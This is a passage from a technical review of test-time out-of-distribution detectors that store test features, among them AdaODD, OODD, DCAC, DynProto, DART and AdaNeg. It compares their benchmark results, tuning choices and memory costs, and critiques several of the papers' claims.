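Zhang and colleagues blame the empty store at the start and the wrong labels that follow, but this may not be the whole explanation. Random labelling errors would push AUROC towards 50%, whereas here the ranking was reversed. The published formula could reverse the ranking even with perfect labels, because it takes both sums over the same $k$ nearest entries. Suppose all the neighbours are 0.4 away and have a weight of 1. An ID input surrounded by training features then scores −0.4 and an OOD input surrounded by stored outliers scores +0.4, although the ID input should score higher.

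A ratio works as intended if the detector searches separately for the nearest ID examples and the nearest OOD examples, then compares the two distances. The excellent result with true labels suggests that Zhang and colleagues did something like this in that test, but it is unclear whether they also did so in the test with self-assigned labels. The failure of that second test is therefore weaker evidence against self-labelled ratio scores than it first appears. AdaODD avoids the empty-store problem because, until it has stored some outliers, it is a static detector that averages distances to ID features.

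### How much AdaODD improves detection

Zhang and colleagues compared AdaODD with the static nearest-neighbour detector on the same networks. The figures are average FPR95 in per cent.

| Training data and network | OOD collections | Static | AdaODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Five standard | 30.77 | 7.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with contrastive training | Five standard | 11.07 | 5.51 |
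| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | Four harder | 29.11 | 20.52 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Four standard | 53.97 | 15.97 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | Four standard | 38.01 | 16.11 |

Contrastive training is the kind mentioned earlier that pulls inputs of the same class together. (Sun and colleagues' own average for the static detector in the first row was 29.2%, so the baseline is close to the original.)

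The gains vary widely between collections. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 59.0% to 4.5% for iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but only from 76.3% to 33.6% for Places. There was little to gain where the static detector already worked very well. With contrastive training, for example, FPR95 on LSUN was 1.8% with either detector. But the gain was also small for near OOD, where there was much more room for improvement. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, as the OOD data, FPR95 fell only from 38.8% to 34.7%. We would expect this from a memory of features, because a stored outlier lowers the scores of both ID and OOD inputs if their features are similar.

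According to the paper, the stronger ViT-B/16 network improves AdaODD further, but the average with ViT-B/16 is slightly worse than with ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 did better on three of the four collections but much worse on textures, where FPR95 was 24.0%, compared with 7.1% for ResNet-50.

All of these results come from an easy kind of stream. After setting the threshold on ID data, Zhang and colleagues fed the detector only OOD inputs, so it couldn't mistakenly store an ID input as an outlier. They then ran ID images through the adapted detector to check whether adaptation had made it worse at recognizing them. They also reported results for mixed and sequential streams on CIFAR-10, which were similar or better, but not on ImageNet, where the improvement is largest.

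They also tested whether changes in the ID images would interfere. Adding Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images in the stream changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on each of four collections, at both mild and severe noise levels. But FPR95 counts only the OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID. The published figures don't include how many noisy ID images the detector rejected or how many it stored as outliers, which a team would also want to know.

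### Choosing the admission margin

The margin $\gamma$ has a large effect on the ImageNet results. The table gives averages over the four OOD collections. The last column is the share of ID images that the detector still accepted after adapting.

| $\gamma$ | FPR95 | ID images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.97% | 93.1% |
| 1.1 | 30.16% | 94.4% |
| 1.2 | 37.81% | 94.65% |
| $\infty$ (stores no test inputs) | 54.32% | 95.0% |

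The adapted detector accepted only 93.1% of ID images, so its 15.97% isn't strictly an FPR95. Loosening the threshold to accept 95% would let through more OOD inputs, though probably not enough to cancel such a large gain. The figures in the bottom row match, collection by collection, those that Sun and colleagues published for a static detector with 1% of the training features, so that row isn't quite AdaODD with storage switched off. This makes little difference, because the static detector in the main comparison scored 53.97%.

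If both kinds of error are equally bad, going from no storage to $\gamma=1.0$ is worthwhile when more than about 5% of inputs are OOD. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1.1 to 1.0 is worthwhile above about 8%. These estimates are optimistic, because they assume the detector learns as well from a mixed stream as from one of only outliers.

It almost certainly doesn't at $\gamma=1.0$. Zhang and colleagues warn that storing every test input adds noise to the memory, which is what this setting does. As shown earlier, if only ten in 1,000 inputs are OOD, roughly nine in ten rejections are mistakes. With $\gamma=1.0$, the detector would store all of these wrongly rejected ID inputs as outliers, with ten times the normal weight. A team that expects few OOD inputs should be very wary of this setting, even though it produced the best ImageNet result.

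A larger margin keeps out more of these mistakes, but it can easily keep out everything. On ImageNet, margins above 1.5 admitted no OOD inputs. This is partly because ResNet features, which are averages of ReLU outputs, are never negative, so two normalised features can be at most 1.41 apart. If $\lambda$ is −0.95, a margin of 1.5 requires an average distance above 1.42, which no input can reach while the memory contains only training features. Before deployment, an engineer should compare $\gamma\lambda$ with the lowest scores the detector can produce.

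### Choosing $\kappa$ and $k$

On CIFAR-10, a larger $\kappa$ always caught more OOD inputs but also rejected more ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues used $\kappa=5$ there and $\kappa=10$ on ImageNet, where the detector still accepted over 93% of ID images. In one place the paper swaps the CIFAR-10 defaults, giving $\kappa=1.5$ and $\gamma=5.0$ instead of $\kappa=5.0$ and $\gamma=1.5$. The swapped values would probably make the detector static, since hardly any input could score five times below the threshold.

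The paper's advice on $k$ also conflicts with its own figures. It suggests setting $k$ to 1% of the training set size, which would be 500 for CIFAR-10 and 12,800 for ImageNet, but it uses 50 and 1,000, both close to 0.1%. The same values worked best for Sun and colleagues' static detector. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, the best $k$ fell in proportion, from 1,000 to 10.

How the detector combines the $k$ distances matters more here than in a static detector. Sun and colleagues found that the distance to the $k$-th neighbour and the average distance performed about equally well. In AdaODD, using only the $k$-th neighbour caught the most OOD inputs on CIFAR-10 but usually accepted fewer than 90% of ID inputs. A single mislabelled entry in that position multiplies the whole score by $\kappa$. The median accepted most ID inputs but detected OOD inputs poorly, so Zhang and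 colleagues chose the average as a compromise.

Normalising the features is essential on ImageNet, where FPR95 rose by 66 points without it. On CIFAR-10, leaving it out slightly improved OOD detection but made the adapted detector reject many more ID images. Sun and colleagues explain that ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, so the distances between ID features can be large even when they point in similar directions, which can mislead a distance-based detector.

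Zhang and colleagues selected $k$ with an existing validation method, but they compared margins on the same four ImageNet collections used for the main results. A team without real OOD examples can't make that comparison. One option is to tune these settings on artificial outliers made from ID images. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) lists several recipes, including cutting an image into 16 patches and shuffling them, averaging two images pixel by pixel, and inverting the colours. These outliers can reveal a margin that admits nothing. They are less useful for choosing between 1.0 and 1.1, because that choice depends on how close the real outliers are to the ID data and how often they arrive.

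### The cost of a memory that keeps growing

A memory that holds ResNet-50 features for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images occupies about 10 gigabytes before the first test input arrives. If a camera sends one image per second and the detector stores the features of every image, the memory grows by about 0.7 gigabytes a day and doubles in 15 days. An exact search compares each input with every entry, so search time also roughly doubles.

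Zhang and colleagues report an inference time of 10.31 milliseconds per ImageNet image for both AdaODD and the static detector. Sun and colleagues had already published the same figure for the static detector, so the AdaODD figure probably excludes the time needed to update the memory. On CIFAR-10, AdaODD takes 5.84 milliseconds and the static detector takes 4.97. Neither comparison covers months of use.

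Adding a feature takes little computation if the index is a plain list, because the program only has to append it. The paper's claim that updates take much less computation than searches is therefore easy to believe for exact search. For very large memories, engineers generally use approximate indexes, which save time by examining only the most promising entries. According to *Incremental IVF Index Maintenance for Streaming Vector Search* (2024), the performance of these indexes can deteriorate if engineers don't update them as the data change. This is a particular concern for AdaODD, since an index organised around the training features may be poorly suited to outliers, which tend to lie elsewhere. Engineers can update an index without rebuilding it, and the analysis in *Accelerating High-Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search with Dynamic Query Preference* (2025) finds that the work in an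 incremental update depends on the number of changed entries, not on the size of the whole index.

Storing each number in two bytes rather than four cuts memory use in half. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) uses this format for static nearest-neighbour detectors. It reports running times 4% to 26% longer with the basic detector than with the energy score, and up to 88% longer with more elaborate variants. The overhead was generally significant only for small networks, which run so fast that the nearest-neighbour search takes up a noticeable share of the time.

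Keeping fewer training features saves much more. With a random 1% of the ImageNet features, Sun and colleagues' static detector had an FPR95 of 54.3%, compared with 54.7% with all of them, and the time per image fell from 10.31 to 7.04 milliseconds. However, a smaller memory would make AdaODD more sensitive to mistakes. If $k$ is also reduced, from 1,000 to 10, a single stored outlier makes up a tenth of an input's neighbours instead of a thousandth. With $\kappa=10$ and equal distances, it nearly doubles the average weighted distance, which could be enough to reject an ordinary ID input.

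None of these measures stops the growth, because AdaODD has no rule for deleting entries. Deleting the oldest first would be a poor choice, since those are the training features. An engineer would need to store them separately and limit only the number of test features.

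## Keeping a fixed-size store of suspected outliers

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps suspected outliers in a separate fixed-size store and subtracts an input's similarity to that store from its similarity to the training data. This avoids two problems with AdaODD, which grows without limit and can give high scores to close copies of stored outliers.

### The algorithm

OODD measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For features of length one, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$, so ranking neighbours by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by distance, as Sun and colleagues' static detector does.

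Before deployment, an engineer takes four random crops of each training image and keeps the one that the classifier labels most confidently. Within each class, the engineer keeps the half of these crops with the highest confidence and stores their features. These features form the in-distribution (ID) dictionary, which doesn't change after deployment.

For a test input with feature $z$, the detector finds the $k$-th most similar entry in the ID dictionary and the $k'$-th most similar entry in the outlier store:

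$$S_{\text{in}}(x)=\cos\bigl(z,z^{\text{ID}}_{(k)}\bigr),\qquad S(x)=S_{\text{in}}(x)-\cos\bigl(z,z^{\text{out}}_{(k')}\bigr)$$

Yang and colleagues set $k$ to 5 for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet, and $k'$ to 5 throughout.

Suppose two inputs both have an ID similarity of 0.70. A static detector can't distinguish them. If their similarities to the outlier store are 0.30 and 0.90, OODD gives them scores of 0.40 and −0.20, and any threshold between those scores accepts the first input and rejects the second.

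The score is half the difference between two squared distances, $\tfrac12(d_{\text{out}}^2-d_{\text{in}}^2)$. OODD therefore compares distances from separate searches for ID and outlier neighbours, as a likelihood ratio should. It also selects its own outliers and works well on most benchmarks, so self-labelling alone probably didn't cause Zhang and colleagues' ratio score to fail.

The outlier store is mainly a priority queue, a list that here keeps the entry with the highest $S_{\text{in}}$ at the front. A new input enters only if it scores below the front entry, which it replaces if the queue is full. For example, a full queue of three might hold entries that scored 0.40, 0.50 and 0.62. An input that scores 0.55 replaces the entry at 0.62. If the next input scores 0.58, it stays out, although it would have entered before that replacement.

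Because the ranking uses only $S_{\text{in}}$, a wrongly stored feature doesn't make the detector more likely to store similar ones, which can happen in AdaODD. Copies of an outlier are also less of a problem for the score. For example, once the store holds five copies of a frozen camera frame, a sixth has an outlier similarity of 1 and gets a very low score.

The copies can still fill the queue. If the frame scores below every other entry in a queue with 128 places, 128 copies of it push out all the others. After that, nothing that scores above the frame can enter, even when the camera works again. As with AdaODD, an engineer could prevent this by not storing near-duplicates.

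### Starting without any outliers

If the queue started empty, its first few entries would have a large effect on the scores. Yang and colleagues therefore fill it in advance with features of low-confidence crops of training images, which are the opposite of the crops in the ID dictionary and often show little of the object. They also put some of these features in a small permanent "memory bank", with five places for CIFAR and 128 for ImageNet. The detector searches the bank and the queue together, so the bank limits how much the scores can change when the queue's contents do.

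To test this, they mixed 10,000 images from ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with 100 outliers and measured AUROC over the first ten batches in each of five runs. Results fluctuated most with an empty queue and least with the crops. Real samples of the test outliers gave higher AUROC early on, but a team wouldn't normally have any.

The crops make little difference over a full test. The supplement to *OODD* reports a far-OOD FPR95 on ImageNet-1K of 27.6% with the crops and 28.8% with an empty queue. On CIFAR-100, the empty queue was slightly better, at 24.3% against 24.7%. Crops are therefore worth considering if the first few hundred decisions matter.

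### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a standard benchmark that sorts outlier datasets into near and far OOD. For CIFAR-100, near OOD consists of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, while far OOD includes handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives the average FPR95, in per cent, for OODD and three other methods. ViM is a static detector that combines the logits with a measure of how far a feature lies outside the main directions of the training features. TULIP is a test-time method that adjusts the classifier's uncertainty using prior assumptions about ID and OOD inputs.

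| Training data | OOD | Nearest neighbours | ViM | TULIP | OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 34.01 | 44.84 | **33.80** | 36.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 24.27 | 25.05 | 24.43 | **17.44** |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 61.22 | 62.63 | **55.07** | 56.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 53.65 | 50.74 | 58.17 | **24.74** |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 60.18 | 59.19 | 54.51 | **53.70** |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 27.27 | 27.20 | 33.94 | **20.89** |
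| ImageNet-1K | Near | 70.87 | 71.35 | **64.96** | 71.41 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 34.13 | **24.67** | 48.01 | 27.63 |

OODD's best result is on CIFAR-100 far OOD, where it halves the error of every other method in the table. On ImageNet-1K far OOD, it improves on nearest neighbours. ViM, which doesn't adapt, has lower error there but also lower AUROC (92.7% against OODD's 93.8%). On ImageNet-1K near OOD, OODD is no better than nearest neighbours.

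Yang and colleagues chose the number of ID neighbours, $k$, using real outliers from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR tests and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests, following OpenOOD's usual practice. Both collections also appear among the test outliers, though with different images. A team that doesn't know what its outliers look like may choose a less suitable $k$.

### What each part contributes

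Yang and colleagues switched the parts of OODD on separately for ImageNet-200. The figures are FPR95 in per cent.

| Parts in use | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain nearest neighbours) | 60.57 | 30.35 |
| Confident crops in the ID dictionary | 58.92 | 26.97 |
| Queue | 53.85 | 21.47 |
| Memory bank of low-confidence crops | 59.14 | 37.09 |
| All three | 53.70 | 20.89 |

The queue accounts for most of the improvement. By itself it appears to lower far OOD FPR95 by 8.9 points, and adding the other two parts lowers it by only another 0.6. The 8.9 points may overstate the queue's contribution, because every figure in the queue row matches the supplement's figures for OODD with an empty starting queue, a version that presumably used the confident crops. If the queue row used them too, it should be compared with 26.97%, and the queue's contribution is 5.5 points, still the largest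 of the three.

The memory bank alone raises far OOD FPR95 by almost seven points. Its low-confidence crops come from training images, so ID inputs may well resemble them more than far outliers do. Subtracting that similarity would then penalise ID inputs more than outliers. Once the queue contains real outliers, these are usually closer to an OOD input than the crops are, and the crops do much less harm.

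An engineer can also add the outlier store to a different starting score, but the gains are usually small. With the energy score, far OOD AUROC rose by 8.0 points on CIFAR-100, but only by 0.4 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on ImageNet-200 and 0.5 on ImageNet-1K. Results with the largest logit were similar. With nearest neighbours, the gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.2 points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that stored features have limited benefit for logit-based scores. Scale may also matter. In the house-number example, the energy scores of the two images differed by about four, but subtracting a cosine similarity between 0 and 1 can change a score by at most one. If they added the two terms, as in OODD's own formula, the outlier store could reorder only inputs whose energy scores were already close. Anyone combining them should first put both terms on a comparable scale.

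### Why far OOD improves more than near OOD

The queue stores the inputs that look least like the training data. Many of these are far outliers, so the queue soon holds useful examples of them. Near outliers score much like ID inputs, so many never enter the queue. Yang and colleagues plotted the scores with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and found that, in the low-scoring tail, ID images overlapped much less with house numbers than with CIFAR-10 images.

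Better examples only partly solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues started with real samples of the test outliers, FPR95 fell from 21.5% to 13.1% on iNaturalist, a far collection, but only from 80.4% to 77.6% on SSB-hard, a near one. As in AdaODD, storing a near outlier also lowers the scores of similar ID inputs.

### How long the queue should be

On ImageNet-200, results changed little over a wide range of queue lengths but worsened when the queue was very long, because it filled with ID features. Yang and colleagues set the queue length to 128 for CIFAR-10, 512 for CIFAR-100 and 2,048 for both ImageNet datasets.

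A queue can't contain more outliers than have arrived. If a camera sends one image per second and 1% of its images are OOD, 2,048 outliers take about 2.4 days to arrive. At 0.1%, they take 24 days. Until then, a queue of that length still holds at least some starting crops or ID images. Later outliers with lower scores will replace these, but a shorter queue fills with outliers sooner. An engineer can estimate a sensible length from the number of outliers expected in the first few days, although that number may be very uncertain.

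The supplement also contains a theorem that, under assumed formulas for the ID and OOD densities, the outlier store helps if the share of true outliers in it exceeds $\eta_1/(\eta_1+\eta_2)$. The two constants describe how strongly stored ID and OOD features affect the density estimates. If they are equal, the threshold is one half. Yang and colleagues don't estimate them, so the theorem doesn't give a purity target that can be used in practice.

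### Speed and storage

Once the network has computed the features, OODD takes 3.98 seconds to score the CIFAR-10 test and 10.13 seconds for ImageNet-200. The nearest-neighbour detector takes 9.61 and 30.17 seconds, and using the largest logit as the score takes 1.20 and 1.45 seconds. Much of OODD's speed advantage over nearest neighbours may come from two shortcuts that a static detector could also use, rather than from the outlier store. Yang and colleagues ran OODD as a matrix multiplication on a graphics processor and kept half as many training features, while the nearest-neighbour detector used a standard library's Euclidean search over the full set.

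With 2,048 places and ResNet-50 features, the queue and memory bank together occupy about 18 megabytes. But Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* that OODD stores about 5.3 gigabytes in total for ImageNet, nearly all of it in the ID dictionary. They also estimate that scoring adds 32% to the computation of a forward pass through the network.

A much smaller ID dictionary might work nearly as well, as one did for Sun and colleagues' static detector. Unlike in AdaODD, shrinking the dictionary wouldn't give more influence to inputs mistaken for outliers, because OODD searches its two stores separately.

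### Replacing the oldest entry instead

Once OODD's queue is full, its front score can only fall, so entry becomes harder over time. If the first outliers are textures with very low scores, they may stay in the queue indefinitely and keep out a new kind of outlier that scores slightly higher. The simplest alternative is a first-in-first-out queue, where each new entry replaces the oldest.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *DCAC*, with a separate store of 20 places for each class. They found that outliers assigned to the same class tend to resemble one another more than they resemble the class's real members. An outlier with an uncertain prediction can therefore help detect a similar one with a confident prediction. DCAC measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the softmax spreads probability over many classes. It stores an input under its predicted class if the input's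 entropy exceeds that of 95% of training images.

DCAC then corrects the logits $f(x)$ before computing any OOD score:

$$\hat f(x)=f(x)-\alpha\sum_i \cos(z,z_i)\,p_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a stored feature and $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities that the classifier gave it, with all but the 20 largest set to zero. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.9 for ImageNet, controls the strength of the correction. When an input resembles stored doubtful inputs, the correction lowers confidence in the classes that the classifier assigned to those stored inputs. The system should still take its class prediction from the original logits, because the corrected ones depend on earlier inputs.

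Wu and colleagues compared three rules for removing entries from the store: first-in-first-out, highest entropy first and lowest entropy first. In a stream where one kind of outlier followed another, first-in-first-out did best because the other two rules left some entries in place for a long time. Separate stores for each class also did better than one shared 20,000-entry store, which filled with landscapes during a run of scenes and was then poorly suited to the plants and animals that might come next. In *DynProto*, a later paper, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested OODD's rule of removing the highest-scoring entry and again found first-in-first-out better, even when all the outliers were mixed together. Both papers used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, in these comparisons, so results might differ with an ordinary classifier.

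When outliers are rare, a first-in-first-out store can fill mostly with ID features. DCAC's entropy threshold is set to admit about 5% of ID inputs, so if 1% of inputs are OOD, roughly five ID features enter for every outlier, even if every outlier qualifies. OODD's rule would gradually replace many of those ID features with lower-scoring outliers, whereas first-in-first-out keeps the mixture as it arrives. The better choice depends on whether new kinds of outlier or contamination by ID features is the bigger concern.

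*Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) extends the fixed-size store to graph data, using two fixed-length priority queues, one for ID features and one for OOD features.

### Results on other image classifiers

DynProto builds on DCAC. It stores up to 30 features per class, groups similar features within each class's store, and replaces each group with its average. It then compares an input with these averages and with one average training feature per class. The next table gives FPR95 in per cent for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ASH-S is a static detector that discards most of a feature's values before computing the score. NINCO and SSB-hard are near-OOD datasets.

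| OOD collection | ASH-S | OODD | ASH-S with DCAC | DynProto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 11.5 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| SUN (scenes) | 28.0 | 42.4 | 17.5 | 17.8 |
| Textures | 12.0 | 16.2 | 11.7 | 23.5 |
| Places (scenes) | 39.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 31.5 |
| NINCO | 65.0 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 46.7 |
| SSB-hard | 82.5 | 80.4 | 70.0 | 49.5 |
| Average | 39.8 | 43.7 | 33.1 | 28.5 |

OODD has a worse average than ASH-S, which doesn't adapt. OODD's figures for the two near-OOD datasets match those in its own supplement, so they aren't an independent check. For iNaturalist, the supplement reports 21.5% rather than 7.1%, and neither follow-up explains the difference.

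DynProto's result on SSB-hard, 49.5%, suggests that overlapping features explain only part of OODD's difficulty with near OOD. DynProto can store up to 30,000 features for ImageNet, compared with OODD's 2,048, and no single type of image can fill the store. But it needs enough outliers in the stream. In a test with CLIP and photographs of textures, its FPR95 was 5.8% when ID and OOD inputs were equally common, 29.2% with 100 ID inputs for each OOD input, and 67.0% with 500. After the first few batches, DynProto chooses what to store by dividing each batch's scores into two groups. At 500 to 1, a batch of 512 inputs contains about one outlier, so nearly everything in the lower group is ID. Adding some images of random noise to the stream, which put more outliers in the lower group, reduced FPR95 to 39.0%.

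Lee and colleagues tested OODD on four more classifiers, using batches of 100 ID and 100 OOD images. The figures are again average FPR95 in per cent.

| Training data and network | Energy | Nearest neighbours | OODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.0 | 71.5 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 58.8 | 67.4 | 31.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 41.1 | 45.9 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet, RegNetY | 38.3 | 84.8 | 74.3 |

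The WideResNet result broadly confirms OODD's large improvement on CIFAR-100. With RegNetY, OODD improved on the very poor nearest-neighbour score it starts from but remained far behind the energy score. With Swin-T, OODD was much worse than plain nearest neighbours. Lee and colleagues don't explain why. A team should therefore test the static score on its own network first, then check that adding the queue improves it.

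Under severe noise, blur and other corruptions applied to both ID and OOD images, FPR95 with WideResNet rose to 54.4% for OODD and 87.2% for nearest neighbours. OODD's ID dictionary still represents clean training images, so corrupted ID inputs can look unfamiliar, but the outlier store evidently recovers some of the lost accuracy.

Lee and colleagues' own detector, DART, stores only one average ID feature and one average outlier feature for each of several network layers. It scores an input by its relative distance to the two. These averages take up 0.04 megabytes for ResNet-50. DART had an FPR95 of 16.0% with RegNetY and 31.9% with Swin-T. With WideResNet, it matched OODD's FPR95 but had a lower AUROC (89.8% against 91.9%).

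With so little stored, an early mistake can reverse the two averages. DART checks for this every ten batches by comparing them with the average feature of the inputs that the classifier labels confidently, and swaps them if necessary. The check failed when ID images were severely corrupted and OOD images only mildly so, and AUROC fell below 1%, probably because the classifier was more confident about the outliers.

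DART is also sensitive to the mix of inputs. With ResNet-50 and iNaturalist, its FPR95 was 14.3% when half the inputs were ID and 68.6% when 90% were. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the averages more slowly reduced the 68.6% to 14.0%. However, an engineer would need representative outliers before deployment to create those balanced batches.

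## Storing test features for vision-language models

Most of the detectors described so far start from a classifier trained on labelled images of its classes. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, can sort images into any named classes without training images of those classes. It can also compare an image with names outside that set, such as "lighthouse" when the classes are animals. These outside names give a detector examples of what isn't ID before the first test input arrives, and the detector can improve those examples with features from the test stream.

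CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on a large collection of captioned images so that an image and its caption would have similar features. To build a classifier, an engineer puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" and computes the phrase's text feature. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose text feature has the highest cosine similarity to the image's feature. The text features serve as the weights in an ordinary classifier's last layer would. An ID input is one that belongs to a named class.

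### Scoring an image against words

Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), a static score that Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the softmax confidence computed from these similarities. For an image feature $z$ and text features $r_y$, all of length one,

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\frac{\max_{y}e^{z\cdot r_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y}e^{z\cdot r_y/\tau}}$$

where $y$ runs over the ID classes and $\tau$ is a temperature. NegLabel, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds thousands of words unrelated to those classes, taken from a word list such as WordNet. Its score is the share of probability that goes to the ID classes:

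$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{P}{P+N},\qquad P=\sum_{y\in\text{ID}}e^{z\cdot r_y/\tau},\qquad N=\sum_{y\in\text{negative}}e^{z\cdot r_y/\tau}$$

Suppose the classes are truck, cat and dog, and a photograph of a lighthouse has similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19 to them. With $\tau=0.01$, its MCM score is 0.84, because "truck" fits better than the other two. If the negative words include "tower", whose similarity to the photograph is 0.27, the NegLabel score is 0.008.

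On ImageNet, NegLabel has an average FPR95 of 25.40% over four OOD collections, compared with 43.93% for MCM. But NegLabel uses the same 10,000 words for all outliers, and those words may describe the outliers it encounters poorly.

### Turning test images into negative examples

*AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) supplements the words with test images. Its memory has ten places for each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names and 10,000 negative words. For each image, the detector does the following:

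1. It computes the NegLabel score.
2. If the score is at least 0.75, it stores the image's feature under the most similar class name. If the score is below 0.25, it stores the feature under the most similar negative word. It doesn't store images in between.
3. If that label's ten places are full, it keeps the ten features whose scores were closest to 0 or 1.
4. It combines each label's stored features with the label's text feature to form a "proxy", a single vector that stands for the label.
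5. It computes the NegLabel formula again with proxies in place of text features, and adds a tenth of the result to the original score.

The simplest proxy is an average of the stored features. Zhang and Zhang prefer an average weighted by each feature's cosine similarity $c$ to the test image, with weight $e^{-5.5(1-c)}$. A feature with a similarity of 0.9 counts about nine times as much as one with a similarity of 0.5. With the proxy score alone, weighting raised far-OOD AUROC only slightly, from 96.20% to 96.35%.

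AdaNeg lowers the average FPR95 from 25.40% to 18.92%. Most of the gain comes from the SUN (20.53% to 9.50%) and Textures (43.56% to 31.27%) datasets, while Places barely changes (35.59% to 34.34%). Near-OOD FPR95 falls only from 69.45% to 67.51%. The memory takes up about 215 megabytes, and speed drops from 592 to 476 images per second.

With chest X-rays as the in-distribution data and CT scans as the outliers, AdaNeg raised AUROC from 63.5% to 93.5%, but FPR95 stayed at 100%. About 5% of the X-rays must therefore have scored at or below every CT scan, which limits AUROC to about 95%. AdaNeg separated the other X-rays from the CT scans almost perfectly.

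AdaNeg stores an image before computing its proxy score, so a newly stored image is compared with a proxy made largely from itself. Its similarity to that proxy is close to 1, which at a temperature of 0.01 outweighs nearly everything else in the score. For such images, the proxy score mostly repeats the decision NegLabel already made. The memory should be most informative for images in the middle range, which AdaNeg doesn't store. The three 2026 methods for ImageNet described below also update before computing the final score.

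AdaNeg's performance also depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs. With SUN as the OOD collection and equal numbers of ID and OOD images, it cut FPR95 from 20.99% to 9.81%. With 1,000 ID images for each OOD image, it raised FPR95 from 23.69% to 26.28%, because misclassified ID images made up more of the negative memory. To correct this, Zhang and Zhang estimate the share of ID images among the last 10,000 inputs and store negatives more cautiously when that share is high. If 90% of recent inputs appear to be ID, the cut-off for storing a negative falls from 0.25 to 0.05. This reduced FPR95 to 18.43% at the 1,000-to-1 ratio.

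AdaNeg also raises classification accuracy on ImageNet from 66.82% to 67.13%, so the reported class predictions depend on the memory. As with DCAC, a team that needs stable predictions should take the class from the uncorrected scores, which in AdaNeg are based on the original text features.

### When text features are a poor guide to images

AdaNeg still begins with text features and mixes image features into them. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* that text features are the wrong vectors for representing classes of images. CLIP puts images and text in the same space, but image features remain visibly separate from text features.

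Their argument starts from an ideal case in which every image has a correct label. They derive the vector $w_y^*$ that would best represent class $y$:

$$w_y^*\propto\sum_{i\in y}(1-\pi_{iy})z_i-\sum_{i\notin y}\pi_{iy}z_i$$

Here $\pi_{iy}$ is the probability that the resulting classifier assigns to class $y$ for image $i$. The formula adds the features of the class's own images, giving more weight to those the classifier is unsure about, and subtracts the features of other images that the classifier confuses with the class. The best vector is therefore a combination of image features. A text feature can't equal that vector if part of it is perpendicular to all the image features. If the rest of the text feature has length $a$, the squared distance between the text feature and the best vector is at least $2(1-a)$, or 0.4 for $a=0.8$.

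This theorem is weaker than it looks, because its bound is zero whenever the image features span the whole space. The CLIP model used here has a 512-dimensional space, so 512 linearly independent image features are enough, and ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. If part of a text feature is perpendicular to all the image features, that part adds nothing to the dot product with any of them, and it affects scores only by shortening the part within their span. A text feature could still point in a poor direction within that span, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

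The method itself keeps one vector per label and stores no individual images. Each vector starts as a text feature. If an image's NegLabel score is at least 0.95, the detector updates the ID vectors, and if it is at most 0.05, the detector updates the negative ones. The gradient step that Hu and colleagues use works out as

$$w_y\leftarrow\text{normalise}\Bigl(w_y+\frac{\eta}{\kappa}\,(p_y-q_y)\,z\Bigr)$$

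where $p_y$ is the probability of label $y$ according to the text features and $q_y$ is its probability according to the current vectors. A vector moves towards the image if the text features give its label more probability than the current vectors do, and away from it otherwise. The constant $\kappa$ is 0.05. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of images used so far on that side, so the ten-thousandth image has a hundredth of the first one's influence. None of this requires gradients through CLIP, and the 11,000 vectors occupy only about 22 megabytes. However, an engineer can't later remove one bad image's influence, as is possible when a memory stores features separately.

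Average FPR95 falls to 12.79%, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points over ten runs. The word list is still essential, since a version that uses only class names has an FPR95 of 30.48%, better than MCM but worse than NegLabel. When the four OOD collections arrived one after another without a reset, the average stayed between 12.60% and 13.50%, even though shrinking steps could make it harder to adapt to new kinds of outlier.

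Hu and colleagues also offer a convergence guarantee, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. It is about agreement with CLIP's own predictions rather than with true labels, and its proof wrongly assumes that normalising two vectors never moves them farther apart.

### Three faults of a growing negative bank

Yifeng Yang, who led the work on OODD, returned to the problem in *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes three problems that can arise from adding negatives during a test: difficult ID images contaminate the bank, the denominator of the NegLabel score grows with the bank, and stored negatives go out of date when the outliers change.

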